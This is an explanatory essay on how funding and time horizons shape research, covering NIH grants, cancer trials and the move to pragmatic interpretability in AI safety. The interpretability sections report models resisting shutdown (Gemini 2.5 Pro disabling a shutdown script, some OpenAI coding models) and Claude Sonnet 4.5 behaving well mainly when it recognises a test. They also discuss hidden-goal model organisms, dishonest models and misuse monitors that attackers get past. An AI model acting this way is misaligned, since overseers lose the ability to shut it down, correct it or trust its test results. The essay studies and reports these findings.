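The two groups' output began to diverge only four or five years after the appointments. Anyone who evaluated the programme after three years, the length of many NIH grants, would have seen no benefit. The institute seems to have understood this, as scientists' output affected its decision whether to keep them only at the second review. It dropped 15.5 percent of its scientists at the first review and 28 percent of those remaining at the second.

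The main weakness is that the appointments were not random. Universities nominated the candidates, and the panel that chose among them may have recognised people who were about to do something new. Differences in funding also complicate the comparison. The blog Nintil puts the institute's support at about $1 million a year per scientist, while the NIH's standard grant averaged $225,000 in 2007, before overheads. Azoulay and colleagues acknowledge that the institute's scientists did not publish more papers per dollar. The comparison also can't separate the effects of longer terms from those of better feedback or the freedom to change projects.

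*Money, Time, and Grant Design* (2023), a survey experiment by Kyle Myers and Wei Yang Tham, examined grant length separately by offering American academics hypothetical grants of randomly chosen sizes and lengths. Longer grants made tenured professors more willing to take risks, but not untenured ones, who presumably still had to worry about their jobs. The effects were small, and researchers cared far more about extra money than extra time. People may misjudge what they would do with a real grant, but the survey is a reason to doubt that longer grants alone would reproduce the institute's results.

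### What does it cost to steer scientists?

The NIH usually lets scientists propose their own topics, but it sometimes sets money aside for a subject and invites applications. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, used these invitations to estimate what it takes to make scientists change the direction of their research. He compared the wording of each invitation with that of scientists' earlier publications, giving more weight to rare terms, and looked at who applied. Pairing roughly 140,000 potential applicants with the invitations produced about 20 million pairs, and the scientist applied in about 5 of every 10,000.

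Closeness to past work mattered far more than money. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the closest 1 percent had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. Myers estimated that getting a scientist to shift research direction by one standard deviation, a fairly small step, required a fourfold increase in expected funding. His 2018 working paper gave the amount as an extra $1 million a year, according to the abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018).

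To show how small the step is, Myers gives the example of a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. A dengue vaccine trial in monkeys would be unusually similar to that work for a next project, while a vaccine trial against the monkey relative of HIV would be about average. Choosing the second trial over the first is roughly the size of step that costs four times as much money. Specialised equipment, knowledge and taste all keep researchers close to their current topics.

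Even so, Myers judged in 2018 that the costs and benefits of directed and undirected research were about equal. By 2020 he thought the extra cost of directed research might be more than offset, because more productive scientists sought the directed grants. In his most thorough comparison, winning either kind of grant raised the average impact of the journals a scientist published in by about 7 percent. Journal impact is a crude measure, though, and it favours topics that other scientists already care about.

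Directed grants can support exploration rather than outsiders' demands. Myers quotes Thomas Insel as saying that his mental health institute used such invitations to support risky science that might suffer in ordinary peer review, and to open up neglected fields.

Officials can also broaden what politicians ask for. During the Zika outbreak of 2016–17, Congress requested research on the virus, and the NIH included a Zika vaccine in a funding call that covered many dangerous viruses and bacteria.

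The US Air Force has provided a cleaner test of how specific a request should be. It ran competitions for small firms to develop particular products, and in 2018 it added open competitions, in which firms could suggest their own ideas. Sabrina Howell and colleagues (2021) compared firms that narrowly won an award with firms that narrowly lost. Winning an open competition made a firm more likely to attract venture capital and to sell its technology to the military. Winning a conventional competition had neither effect, but it made the firm more likely to win more conventional awards. The Air Force got more useful technology when it did not specify the product. However, these firms were developing products, and Howell and colleagues could follow the open competitions for only a few years.

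There is less evidence on agencies modelled on DARPA, whose managers set technical targets and can stop projects that fall behind. Anna Goldstein and colleagues (2020) followed 25 start-ups that ARPA-E, the energy version, funded in 2010. The start-ups patented more than rejected applicants and other clean-technology firms, but did no better in business than the other firms. The sample was small and the managers were trying to pick the best companies, so it is hard to tell how much the agency's methods contributed.

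### Research that takes too long to pay

Cancer trials are useful for studying how the wait for results affects research, because the wait varies while the customer stays much the same. In *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*, Budish, Roin and Williams (2015) divided cancers into 201 groups by organ and stage and counted the clinical trials open to each group between 1973 and 2011. A company usually has to show that its drug helps patients live longer, so trials take longer when patients survive longer. One trial for advanced prostate cancer took 3 years, and one for an early form took 18.

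An American patent lasts 20 years, and companies usually apply for it when they discover a drug:

years of protected sales = 20 − years from patent application to sale

If each prostate trial had begun on the day of the patent application, the first drug would have had 17 years of protection and the second only 2. The law can give back up to five years, which narrows the gap but does not close it.

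The number of trials follows this pattern. Cancers that had spread, which had a five-year survival rate of about 10 percent, had nearly 12,000 trials. Cancers that had not spread, which had a survival rate of about 70 percent, had about 6,000. Fewer than 500 trials aimed at prevention. Across the 201 groups, a survival rate 10 percentage points higher was associated with 8.7 percent fewer trials.

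Early cancers might have fewer trials because they are harder to treat or because their patients want new drugs less. To check, Budish and colleagues looked at leukaemias and lymphomas. Regulators accept blood counts and similar measures as evidence that a drug for these cancers works, so companies do not have to wait for deaths. Among these cancers, longer survival was not associated with fewer trials. Where patients die quickly and these measures save little time, blood cancers had about as many trials as other cancers, which makes it less likely that blood cancers are simply easier to study.

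Public funders also preferred shorter trials, but less strongly than private funders did. For each 10-point rise in the survival rate, the number of publicly funded trials fell by 8.6 percent and the number of privately funded trials fell by 13 percent. All six drugs that American regulators had approved for preventing cancer relied on either publicly funded trials or a measure used in place of survival.

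Budish and colleagues estimate that American patients diagnosed in 2003 lost about 890,000 years of life because of long waits for trial results. Faster trials would help even a perfectly patient funder, so this figure doesn't measure companies' shortsightedness. They also could not separate impatience from the effect of patents, and about half of the trials had no record of who paid. Still, the study is the strongest evidence here that a short time horizon changes which research gets done, because the difference shrinks where results arrive sooner.

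### Would the results hold in a field without a paradigm?

Blood counts worked as a substitute for survival because doctors had good reason to think they tracked it. A field without a paradigm may not know which quick measures track its goal. If its funder wants faster results, researchers can still offer such a measure, but they will then be under pressure to score well on it. The field can get very good at that without getting closer to its goal.

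Citations are also harder to interpret in a divided field. When Azoulay and colleagues count highly cited papers, they rely on biologists roughly agreeing on what good work is. Among early eighteenth-century electricians, a citation count might mostly have measured which school had the most members. The Howard Hughes reviews would have a similar problem in such a field, because an expert panel drawn from one school could mistake a rival school's progress for failure.

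Switching costs might be lower in a young field than Myers found, because people have less specialised equipment and training to give up. But members of rival schools may be more attached to their approach than a virologist is to studying dengue. His data cannot settle this, because nearly everyone in them already worked in an established discipline.

The studies also compare people, grants or projects within a larger system. The Howard Hughes scientists explored while thousands of NIH-funded colleagues kept producing methods, data and trained students for them to use. Comparing 73 scientists with their peers cannot show whether giving everyone the same freedom would produce more discoveries or leave too few people doing the ordinary work that explorers depend on.

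Azoulay and Li (2022), in *Scientific Grant Funding*, urge funders to run randomised experiments on their own grants. A funder could do this within a young field, for example by randomly assigning its grants to last three or seven years. Randomising across fields would be harder because there are too few of them, ideas and people move between them, and, if the delays in TRACES are typical, the funder would have to wait 20 or 30 years for the results.

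## What has the turn to usable results done to interpretability research?

Many people in AI safety doubt they have 20 or 30 years to wait for a discovery to become useful. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of AI models' internal workings, used to be among the more patient in the field. The most ambitious hoped to understand neural networks completely and trusted that practical benefits would follow. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the company's interpretability team had given up this goal in favour of work it expected to be useful sooner.

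### Does interpretability have a paradigm?

AI safety as a whole fairly clearly lacks a paradigm. In the comments on the announcement, Richard Ngo, who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, wrote that large parts of the field were not even attempting work that could solve misalignment, the problem of AI systems pursuing goals their makers did not intend. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind replied with a list of projects, such as monitoring a model's written reasoning, that he thought could make the difference between catastrophe and safety. They disagreed about what would count as a solution, and Kuhn saw the same kind of disagreement in fields without a paradigm.

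Interpretability is harder to classify. In *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, Lee Sharkey argues that the field inherited a paradigm, pointing to its close parallels with neuroscience. Researchers who look for the inputs that most excite an artificial neuron are doing what David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel did with real neurons in 1959. Switching off part of a network resembles cooling or burning part of a brain. Finding an artificial neuron that responds to Donald Trump counts as a contribution for much the same reason as finding a human neuron that responds to Jennifer Aniston.

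Sharkey also describes two "waves", or small paradigms, within the field. In the first, from about 2012, researchers showed that networks contain recognisable structure but ran into trouble because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. The second began in 2022 with a detailed study of an explanation for this that researchers had proposed some years earlier. Sharkey thought that this wave was also in crisis by 2025.

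Adam Shai replied that the inherited framework was probably the wrong one. Neuroscientists can blame their slow progress on the difficulty of experimenting on brains, but the same ideas have not led to much progress on artificial networks either, even though researchers can read and change every number in them. Another commenter, TsviBT, asked what else to call a field with no remotely satisfactory paradigm for the parts that matter. Sharkey was not sure that the label should affect what anyone does.

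Both sides have a point, because the inheritance gave interpretability tools and puzzles but no agreed standard of success. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in their survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that the field's scope and standards are still evolving. Interpretability does not yet have a paradigm by the practical test of whether its members can agree that a piece of work has succeeded. The field's most popular recent tool shows how much trouble this lack of agreement can cause.

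### What sparse autoencoders do

A language model turns words into long lists of numbers, called activations, and processes them in many steps before producing words again. A single neuron may respond to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars, although researchers once hoped that each neuron would stand for one thing. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more things, or "features", than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction in the activations instead of its own neuron.

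Two neurons can represent three features, for example, if the features' directions lie 120 degrees apart in a plane. A readout of one feature then also includes −½ times the value of any other active feature, because cos 120° = −½. This does little harm if the features are seldom active together.

A sparse autoencoder tries to undo the mixing. It is a small extra network that learns a long list of directions and rebuilds each activation from just a few of them. In its simplest form,

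x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

where x̂ is the rebuilt copy of an activation x, each d is a direction, and each f is the strength of that feature, which is usually zero. Training makes the following quantity as small as possible:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The squared term is the error in the copy. The rest is a penalty for using many features, and λ sets its strength. Researchers then look at the texts that activate a feature most strongly and guess what the feature stands for.

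Google DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on this method, after Anthropic had published promising results with it. The team mostly measured how small the copy's error was for a given number of active features. Its designs improved by this measure, but nobody knew how useful the improvement was. A perfect copy made from a few readable features would have been very useful, but one slightly better than the previous copy might have been no use at all.

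Google DeepMind's interpretability team now thinks it learned little in its first six months of work on sparse autoencoders about whether they could make activations readable. It learned more by testing them on practical tasks. The team had predicted that a classifier built from readable features would cope better with unfamiliar data, and that prediction was mostly false. The autoencoders also did poorly when researchers used them to make a model forget something. But they were good at finding things nobody had been looking for, such as an internal signal for whether a model can recall any facts about the person or place in a question.

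The team decided that sparse autoencoders did not justify the field's investment in them. Others have not given up on them. *Methodological disaster zone*, a set of comic verses about interpretability, mentions a paper written to rebut the finding that simple methods beat sparse autoencoders at steering a model. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) still called sparse autoencoders a valuable tool and described a new version.

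This episode suggests that a field's own measures can distort its work, as outsiders' measures can. Interpretability researchers chose the copying error as their measure without any customer asking for it. Like the electricians with their pan balances, they could take more careful readings without knowing what the readings meant.

### Google DeepMind's new rules

In July 2025 the team's leader, Neel Nanda, told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that he had moved from seeing a "low chance of incredibly big deal" to a "high chance of medium big deal". In its December announcement, the team applied this view to how it chooses projects.

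Each project should serve a "North Star", a goal that matters for the safety of future AI, such as finding out whether a powerful system has hidden aims. Nobody can study those systems yet, so the team picks a proxy task, which can be measured on today's models and stands in for the goal. In one example, researchers gave a model a hidden goal and other teams tried to discover it. Success would show some understanding of the model, so a proxy task need not be a narrow product test. This task was imperfect because the teams' dataset included some obviously suspicious training documents, and some solutions amounted to an elaborate search for them.

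Researchers may also start from curiosity, but within limits:

1. They start in a setting that resembles future systems in some important way, and avoid tiny toy models unless they have a convincing reason to use one.
2. They explore freely for a fixed period. The team aims to know within two weeks whether a direction is promising.
3. They then look for a proxy task, which may be as simple as a prediction that changing one thing in the model will change its behaviour in a certain way.
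4. If they can't find one, they may extend the period once and should then move on.

They should also try the simplest methods first. For instance, the team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it had finished a set of maths problems. They didn't need to look inside the model, because its written reasoning showed that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they told it clearly that shutdown came first, it always complied. Another group later found that some OpenAI coding models occasionally resisted shutdown even when given a clear instruction like this.

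The team wants its research to be useful within about ten years, and particularly values work that would help if human-level AI arrives in two to five. But it says it would want quick feedback even if such AI were 20 years away, because researchers easily fool themselves. In a talk called *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda adds that a test on a real task can show that an insight is true, but true insights are not always useful. The link to a North Star is supposed to ensure usefulness.

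A researcher whose idea fails after two weeks keeps her job and tries another, so a two-week limit is less harsh than it sounds beside the three-year grants that seem to discourage risky biology. In Manso's model, too, exploration is worthwhile only if people can abandon what isn't working. The limit is more dangerous for ideas that show nothing for months, and the team concedes that some research, such as designing new kinds of network, needs longer periods.

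### The test that Claude Sonnet 4.5 saw through

The announcement's main example is Anthropic's 2025 pre-release testing of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the measured rate of misbehaviour had dropped to 0 percent. The result was less reassuring because the model had also become much better at recognising tests and behaving well in them. When Anthropic's interpretability researchers altered the model's internal activity to make it less aware of being tested, the rate rose to about 8 percent.

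They did this without a full explanation of the model, using a simple technique that sparse autoencoders did not beat. This is good evidence that partial understanding can be useful, since the original tests alone would have been falsely reassuring. The 8 percent figure is less certain. The true rate could be higher, because the change only partly removed the model's awareness. It could also be lower if the change itself made the model behave worse, which Google DeepMind considers possible but unlikely.

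The work began in a way that fits poorly with the new rules. Jack Lindsey, who leads the Anthropic team, says it started when someone wondered what would happen if they made the model think it was in real use. Lindsey finds objective tasks helpful at the end of a project but not particularly during it. Several ways of altering the model stopped it from mentioning tests without changing how much it misbehaved, so the researchers had to keep experimenting with the model to find out what was happening. Aiming for a higher rate of misbehaviour would have ruined the measurement.

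Researchers on another project connected with Lindsey's team spent a month or two on the vague question of what a model's "Assistant" character is before they found something they could test. Google DeepMind accepts both examples, but says that Lindsey's group has unusually good judgement and early access to new models, so it is more likely to find something interesting through open-ended exploration. This is plausible, but it means that applying the two-week rule requires guessing which researchers can be trusted to explore.

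### The case for full understanding

A few days after the announcement, Leo Gao's *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) defended the goal that Google DeepMind had dropped. Gao, who works at OpenAI but was giving his personal opinion, compared partial methods to debugging a program by making it print messages. Each message gives one small clue, whereas a proper debugger shows what the program is doing, including where the programmer's assumptions were wrong.

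Gao also expects future AI to differ a great deal from today's, and someone who knows why a safety method works is more likely to foresee when it will stop working. One of his commenters added that a partial method can lose its value through use. If developers train a model until a warning signal disappears, the model may learn to hide the signal and keep the bad behaviour. Developers who understood what caused the behaviour could correct the cause instead.

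Gao agrees with Google DeepMind that research needs good feedback, but he thinks aiming for full understanding provides its own. Researchers can test a written explanation of a feature by replacing the feature's real activity with the activity the explanation predicts, then checking whether the model still performs as well. They can test a circuit, the part of a network that supposedly produces some behaviour, by fixing everything outside it at its average value and checking whether the behaviour remains.

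The field has made progress by these measures. In 2022 researchers explained a simple language behaviour with a circuit of over two dozen attention heads, the components that move information between words. Each head has 64 channels, so the circuit has more than 1,500. Gao's team at OpenAI has since explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, and its explanations passed a slightly stricter test.

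As Gao says, the comparison isn't quite fair, because his team trained new models to be easy to understand, while the 2022 researchers worked on an existing one. He also acknowledges that every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest tests proposed so far. Researchers therefore use weaker tests and hope to tighten them, but nobody is keen to publish a result that looks no more impressive than an old one and differs only in having passed a harder test. Gao reasonably wants the field to reward rigour more, but researchers don't yet share that standard.

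The sharpest reply came from a commenter who doubted that full understanding is possible even in principle, because AI models absorb more of the world's detail than a person can hold in their head. Even answering one question with certainty would require ruling out hidden structure anywhere in the model. And if Gao would settle for explanations that are more reliable than today's, the commenter saw little reason to call the programme ambitious rather than pragmatic. I think the commenter is right that certainty is out of reach, but that Gao could still get much better explanations than anyone has now.

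### Do breakthroughs have a plan?

Ngo objects to choosing projects by asking which will have the most impact within ten years. He thinks this steers people away from important science, which more often comes from open-ended curiosity. Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how mechanics and evolution would change the world, especially before they had developed the theories. Ngo asks what would have happened if they had considered only plans likely to work within a decade.

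This is Polanyi's argument about relativity applied to a single field. It has the same weakness, since Google DeepMind's researchers start from a problem rather than a theory. Newton and Darwin are also famous successes, and nobody has counted the people who followed their curiosity and found nothing. Ngo's worry is most serious if safety depends on a concept that nobody has yet, because researchers might then spend all their time on small tasks on current models without getting any closer to it.

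Shah replied that the vast majority of the world's progress comes from modest steps, and that many such steps could substantially reduce the danger. Ngo then clarified that he accepts that what he calls engineering can reduce risk, but thinks it relies on luck. He wants more science, meaning work that could reveal something fundamental about intelligence and would let people know in advance that a solution will hold. He also said that his harshest remarks were about other parts of AI safety, and that interpretability is one of only two areas he considers robustly good.

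Another commenter pointed out that curiosity also drove much of the AI progress that now worries people. Ngo answered that early AI researchers were trying to understand thinking, and that the field put this aside when deep learning offered easier-to-read scores. That fits the history of benchmarks fairly well, though the early researchers also made little progress despite their freedom.

In their announcement, Google DeepMind's researchers anticipated the objection that they were trading breakthroughs for quick wins, and admitted that "this might be true". They disagree among themselves about how much curiosity-driven work the field needs. They argue only that there is too much of it now, because most researchers enjoy it. This is more an impression than a finding, since they find it hard to tell how many people are really attempting full understanding.

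*In Defense of Curiosity* (2025), by David Bau, who runs an academic interpretability lab, defends curiosity with the history of the telescope. Bau recalls that Venetian craftsmen were making lenses for spectacles by 1600. In 1609 Galileo used Venetian glass to build a telescope, and the city's senators doubled his salary because it could spot distant ships. He then pointed it at the sky and found moons around Jupiter.

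A reader objected that Galileo was not idly curious, since he had long wrestled with whether the Earth moves. Bau agreed and revised the post. The story is a good example of a craft supplying a science with tools, but it is a weak argument against time limits, because Galileo needed only about a week to work out that the specks beside Jupiter were moving with it. Newton is a better case for patience, since he took some twenty years to get from his first thoughts on gravity to the *Principia*.

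### Do scores crowd out understanding?

In the 2026 blog post *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, Yogesh complains instead about projects that have to both explain a model and score well on a task. Researchers who look inside a model do extra work, Yogesh says, but then compete on the task score against people who skip that work. Methods survive if they beat the simple alternatives, whether or not they taught anyone how the model works. Yogesh advises researchers to choose either understanding or the score.

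The shutdown study illustrates the concern, since reading the model's reasoning was enough and nobody had a reason to investigate further. But the team did learn why the model behaved as it did, which is a kind of understanding. Yogesh's advice also doesn't account for tests like the hidden-goal exercise, where a high score requires some insight into the model.

Yogesh's main example is a tool from Anthropic. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train a language model to describe another model's activations in words. People can read these descriptions straight away, whereas Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes the features of a sparse autoencoder as complex objects that have to be interpreted. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that AI agents with the tool did better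 than agents without it at investigating a model that researchers had trained to misbehave.

The describing model is itself a black box. It might add plausible details that the activation does not contain, and nobody can trace a phrase back to the numbers that produced it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge this and checked their findings with independent methods. The tool is therefore best used as a source of leads, and a claim that its descriptions record what the model was thinking would be weak.

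### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

Interpretability research has produced a result like the salmon that seemed to respond to photographs. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) replaced the learned settings of BERT, a language model, with random ones and fed it 300 sentences from film reviews. Several patterns in its activations still correlated with whether a review was favourable, and a probe (a simple classifier that reads activations) could tell favourable reviews from unfavourable ones better than chance.

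The network had learned nothing about films or language, but even a random network passes on some information about which words were in its input, and a probe can learn to use it. A successful probe therefore shows that information is present, not that the model computed or uses it. Other researchers have used sparse autoencoders to find readable-looking features in random networks, and in earlier work Méloux and co-workers found plausible circuits in them.

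Méloux and colleagues suggest running every method on a randomised copy of the network as well as the real one. For probes, this removed some false discoveries and made many of the remaining effects much smaller. They consider this test a very low bar, because even in trained networks several incompatible explanations can fit the same evidence.

Suppose a network gives the right answer if either of two pathways, A or B, is working. A researcher who keeps only A will find that it is enough to produce the answer, and one who keeps only B will find the same. Both circuits pass the test, though neither is the full explanation. If the researcher instead switches off A in the full network, the answer is still right, which makes A look unimportant.

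In statistics, a question of this sort has a unique answer only if different explanations predict different observations:

θ ≠ θ′ implies P(θ) ≠ P(θ′)

where θ and θ′ are two explanations and P is what each leads one to expect. Méloux and colleagues argue that most common questions in interpretability fail this condition. Researchers should therefore say exactly which question an explanation is meant to answer and how uncertain it is.

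A small and faithful circuit need not be the only one, which is a problem for Gao's programme. It matters less to someone who only wants a probe to sort good inputs from bad, as long as the probe keeps working on new data. Méloux and colleagues side with the pragmatists in judging explanations by how well they support prediction and control. But their paper shows that pragmatists need careful statistics, because a random network can produce a respectable score.

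### What has each programme produced?

The pragmatic side of the field soon had a tool in use. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, January 2026) described probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read activations that Google's model already computes, so they add almost no computation. The best probes were about as accurate as a language model checking each request, with less than a ten-thousandth of the computation. Sending the 8 percent of cases where the probe was uncertain to a language model seemed to reduce errors further.

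Probes trained on short requests did badly on long ones. If a probe averages its score over every word, 20 suspicious words in a text of 20,000 get only a thousandth of the weight. Kramár and colleagues got better results by having the probe use the highest-scoring words instead. Their work informed monitors that Google now runs in Gemini, but it did little to stop attackers who keep adapting their requests until one gets through.

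These probes are useful, but they are not the best evidence for the new strategy. Google DeepMind distinguishes between proxy tasks, which stand in for problems with future AI, and applied work, where the present task is itself the goal. Catching today's misuse is mostly applied work. It shows that people trained in interpretability can build good products, but not whether we can learn much about more dangerous systems from their proxy tasks.

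The ambitious programme has produced explanations on a much smaller scale. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* describes how Gao's team trained models with most connections absent and found small circuits sufficient for simple behaviours. OpenAI calls this "a very ambitious bet" and expects it to take a long time to extend the work to its most powerful models. It acknowledges in another account of the work, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, that mechanistic interpretability has so far been less immediately useful than other approaches. The public has been able to explore one of the models on Neuronpedia's *CircuitGPT-Python* (2026) since February.

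Interpretability research still has far to go. *AlgZoo*, a post from January 2026, presented a collection of models that nobody had yet interpreted, though each had fewer than 1,500 parameters, compared with AlexNet's 60 million in 2012. In November 2026, Barez and colleagues still described detailed analysis of the largest models as expensive and sometimes intractable. They also thought it unclear whether building models to be readable would ever lead to complete understanding.

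### Where does the pressure come from?

In its announcement, the Google DeepMind team denies that it changed course because it had to prove itself useful to Google. It says it has a lot of freedom and that people outside the big AI companies had argued for the same approach. OpenAI's support for Gao's work is also evidence that an AI company need not demand quick results from its interpretability researchers.

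The company may still have influenced the team indirectly. People who work at a company see its problems first and have access to its models, so those problems are the easiest for them to study. The Gemini probes are an obvious example. But nothing in the published record suggests that managers gave the team an order, and the team's stated reasons are enough to explain its decision.

The pressure therefore seems to come mainly from the researchers' own goals, as it did at first with Davenport, though Google DeepMind's team is far more willing to test its claims. It is mostly yardstick pressure, because proxy tasks change what counts as success but leave researchers free to choose their methods. The expectation that powerful AI may arrive soon adds deadline pressure. Google contributes to this by developing AI quickly, even if it never sets the team a deadline.

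### Gains, losses and a missing comparison

The clearest gain is better evidence about how well the field's tools work. Testing sparse autoencoders on practical tasks revealed weaknesses that a year of measuring their reconstruction error had not. Researchers also found behaviour worth studying in newer models, such as Sonnet 4.5's awareness that it was being tested, but companies would have built those models whether or not interpretability was useful. It is less clear whether the promise of usable results gave researchers any access they would not have had as employees.

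So far, the turn to usable results has probably exposed more weak claims than it has protected. This could change if companies begin to rely on tools whose makers also report the test scores. A company might be glad to have a lie detector that catches only models that openly admit to lying, since, as Google DeepMind warns, such a detector would do very well on an easy test.

No important line of work has disappeared. Anthropic continues to develop sparse autoencoders, OpenAI has pursued sparse circuits, and Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, a new public collection of interpretability tools, three weeks after announcing its turn to usable results. But neural networks were out of favour for decades before most AI researchers recognised their value, so one year is far too short to tell whether the field has lost something it needs.

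Differences between the two companies' results are hard to attribute to their goals, because their people, models and methods also differ. They also disagree about which results to compare. Google DeepMind wants ambitious work to show its value on practical tasks, while Gao wants stricter tests of whether an explanation is faithful. A hidden-goal exercise might satisfy both, since the organisers know the right answer and finding it takes some understanding. So far, though, sparse circuits explain only simple behaviours in small models, which may be too simple to have a hidden goal.

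## How do funders and labs divide AI safety research?

Interpretability is one part of AI safety research, and much of the rest is closer to today's products. Most counted safety researchers train current models to behave better, test them for dangerous abilities or defend them against misuse. Perhaps a few dozen work mainly on theory. These estimates are rough because the available counts use different definitions of safety and of a safety researcher.

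### Where the staff are

The most detailed estimates come from Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, which covers the year to the end of November 2025. It divides the field into about 70 research areas and, for most of them, gives a rough estimate of how many people work on the area full time.

| Research area | What its researchers do | Estimated full-time staff |
|---|---|---|
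| Iterative alignment | Adjust models until they behave better | More than 500 |
| Reverse engineering | Work out how a network computes its answers | 100–200 |
| Safeguards | Build filters and monitors around a model | 100 or more |
| Capability evaluations | Test what models can do | 100 or more |
| Red-teaming | Attack models to find out how they fail | 100 or more |
| Guaranteed-safe AI | Prove that an AI system's output meets a formal specification | 10–100 |
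| Control | Limit the harm from a model that may be working against its developers | 5–50 |
| Natural abstractions | Develop a theory of how minds form concepts | 1–10 |
| Learning-theoretic agenda | Build a mathematical theory of intelligent agents | 3 |

Eight areas of theory have headcount estimates, which add up to between 14 and 73 people. That sum may count people more than once if they appear in several areas.

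Another estimate from 2025 put the whole technical field at about 600 full-time staff, twice as many as in 2022. That is hard to reconcile with more than 500 in iterative alignment alone. The estimates probably differ on whether people who tune commercial models count as safety researchers. The field is overwhelmingly applied if they count, but much smaller and with a larger share of exploratory work if they don't.

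Arb Research spent only about two hours on each entry. A reader from AE Studio found three made-up paper titles in the company's entry, apparently from a language model, which the reviewers corrected. A more lasting flaw is that the review mostly covers work on problems that people already know how to write papers about. The reviewers admit this and say they tried to include earlier-stage ideas but generally failed. Theory and open-ended work are therefore probably somewhat larger than the table suggests.

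### What the conferences publish

In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used a language model to classify 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences by title and abstract. Silva defined safety narrowly, as work on the risk that advanced AI might pursue the wrong goals, escape control or help someone cause a catastrophe. By this definition, the number of safety papers grew from 34 in 2020 (0.5 percent of that year's papers) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4 percent).

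Of the 2,182 safety papers at these conferences in those six years, 35 percent were about interpretability, 19 percent about red-teaming and 18 percent about training models to behave as intended. The number of theoretical papers, a group called agent foundations, changed little, from six in 2020 to about eight in 2025. Their share fell from 17.6 percent to 0.6 percent because the total number of safety papers grew from 34 to 1,282.

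Silva's count of safety papers more than doubled between 2024 and 2025, while Arb Research thinks the field grows by about 20 percent a year, so much of the growth in papers probably came from outside the established safety community. Machine learning researchers who take up safety naturally start with the models and scores they already use. Of the safety papers, 94 percent use automated metrics and fewer than 1 percent use evidence from deployed systems.

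The number of safety papers depends heavily on how safety is defined. *Brainrot* (2026) counted more than 2,000 in 2025 at a similar set of conferences, about 12 percent of all papers there. Silva also checked 1,882 papers that an earlier study with a broader definition had classified as safety research. Only 27 percent met the narrow definition, and most of the others fell under reliability or general machine learning.

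Silva chose the narrow definition because it resembles the one in AI companies' own safety policies, but criticises what it leaves out. Only eight of the safety papers mention race, and none names Black communities. Silva concedes that the definition partly causes this, since it classes most work on social bias as ethics, but finds the same pattern in the words that papers use for racial harm and in where they appear. The definition also affects any assessment of how practical safety research is, because it mostly excludes studies of discrimination by systems already in use, which are some of the most practical work on AI.

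### Why tests have customers

The two counts differ especially widely on testing for dangerous capabilities. Silva found only 11 papers on such testing and one on biological risks. Arb Research estimates that at least 100 people work on capability evaluations, and 10 to 50 on tests of whether models could help someone build biological or chemical weapons. The most likely explanation is that most of this work never becomes a conference paper. Companies report it in system cards, the documents they publish with a new model. OpenAI's are about 60 pages long and now contain much of its public safety work.

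The demand for these tests comes from a chain of commitments:

1. A company publishes a framework that names dangerous abilities, usually to do with weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and sets thresholds for them.
2. Before it releases a model, its staff have to find out whether the model has crossed a threshold.
3. If it has, or if they cannot rule that out, they need safeguards that work before the release can go ahead.
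4. The company publishes the results, and outsiders compare them with what it promised.

The law now requires part of this chain. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. It applies to all five companies in Arb Research's comparison, four of which also come under at least part of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

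Each model release sets a deadline for test results, but nobody has to delay a product because a theory of agents is unfinished. This pressure shapes what researchers study even if managers never tell them what to work on, because the jobs are in work that has deadlines. The resulting research isn't necessarily shallow. Between 30 and 70 people now study whether models know about themselves and can tell when someone is testing them, a question that became urgent because such awareness could make test results unreliable.

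Silva goes further and argues that the frameworks determine which evaluations get built, and that evaluations in turn influence which research people can fund and publish. The first claim is convincing, but the second fits the figures less well, since the tests that the frameworks require most directly are nearly absent from the conferences, and the frameworks seem so far to have created more jobs than papers.

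### What companies choose to publish

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) provides a baseline for judging recent changes. It sorts 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024 by the category that fits each best. Improving the use of human feedback in training accounted for 39 percent of the papers, mechanistic interpretability for 24 percent, robustness for 13 percent, safety evaluations for 11 percent and control for none.

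Delaney and colleagues asked what a company might gain from each kind of research, such as a better reputation, easier compliance with regulation or a more useful product. Researchers developed training on human feedback as a safety technique, for example, but it also makes a chatbot more helpful and less likely to embarrass the company. Delaney and colleagues identified three subjects that companies had little reason to take up: safety between interacting AI systems, systems designed to be safe from the start, and "model organisms", which are models deliberately trained to misbehave so that researchers can study them.

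The prediction about model organisms was wrong, at least at Anthropic. In 2025 its researchers published work on a model with a hidden goal and on a collection of dishonest models. Such models proved useful for checking whether a test or a lie detector works, which gave the research a near-term use. The other two predictions have held up better. Much of the support for guaranteed-safe AI comes from governments and philanthropists, and Arb Research estimates that only about 20 to 25 people work on the two main areas of safety among multiple AI systems.

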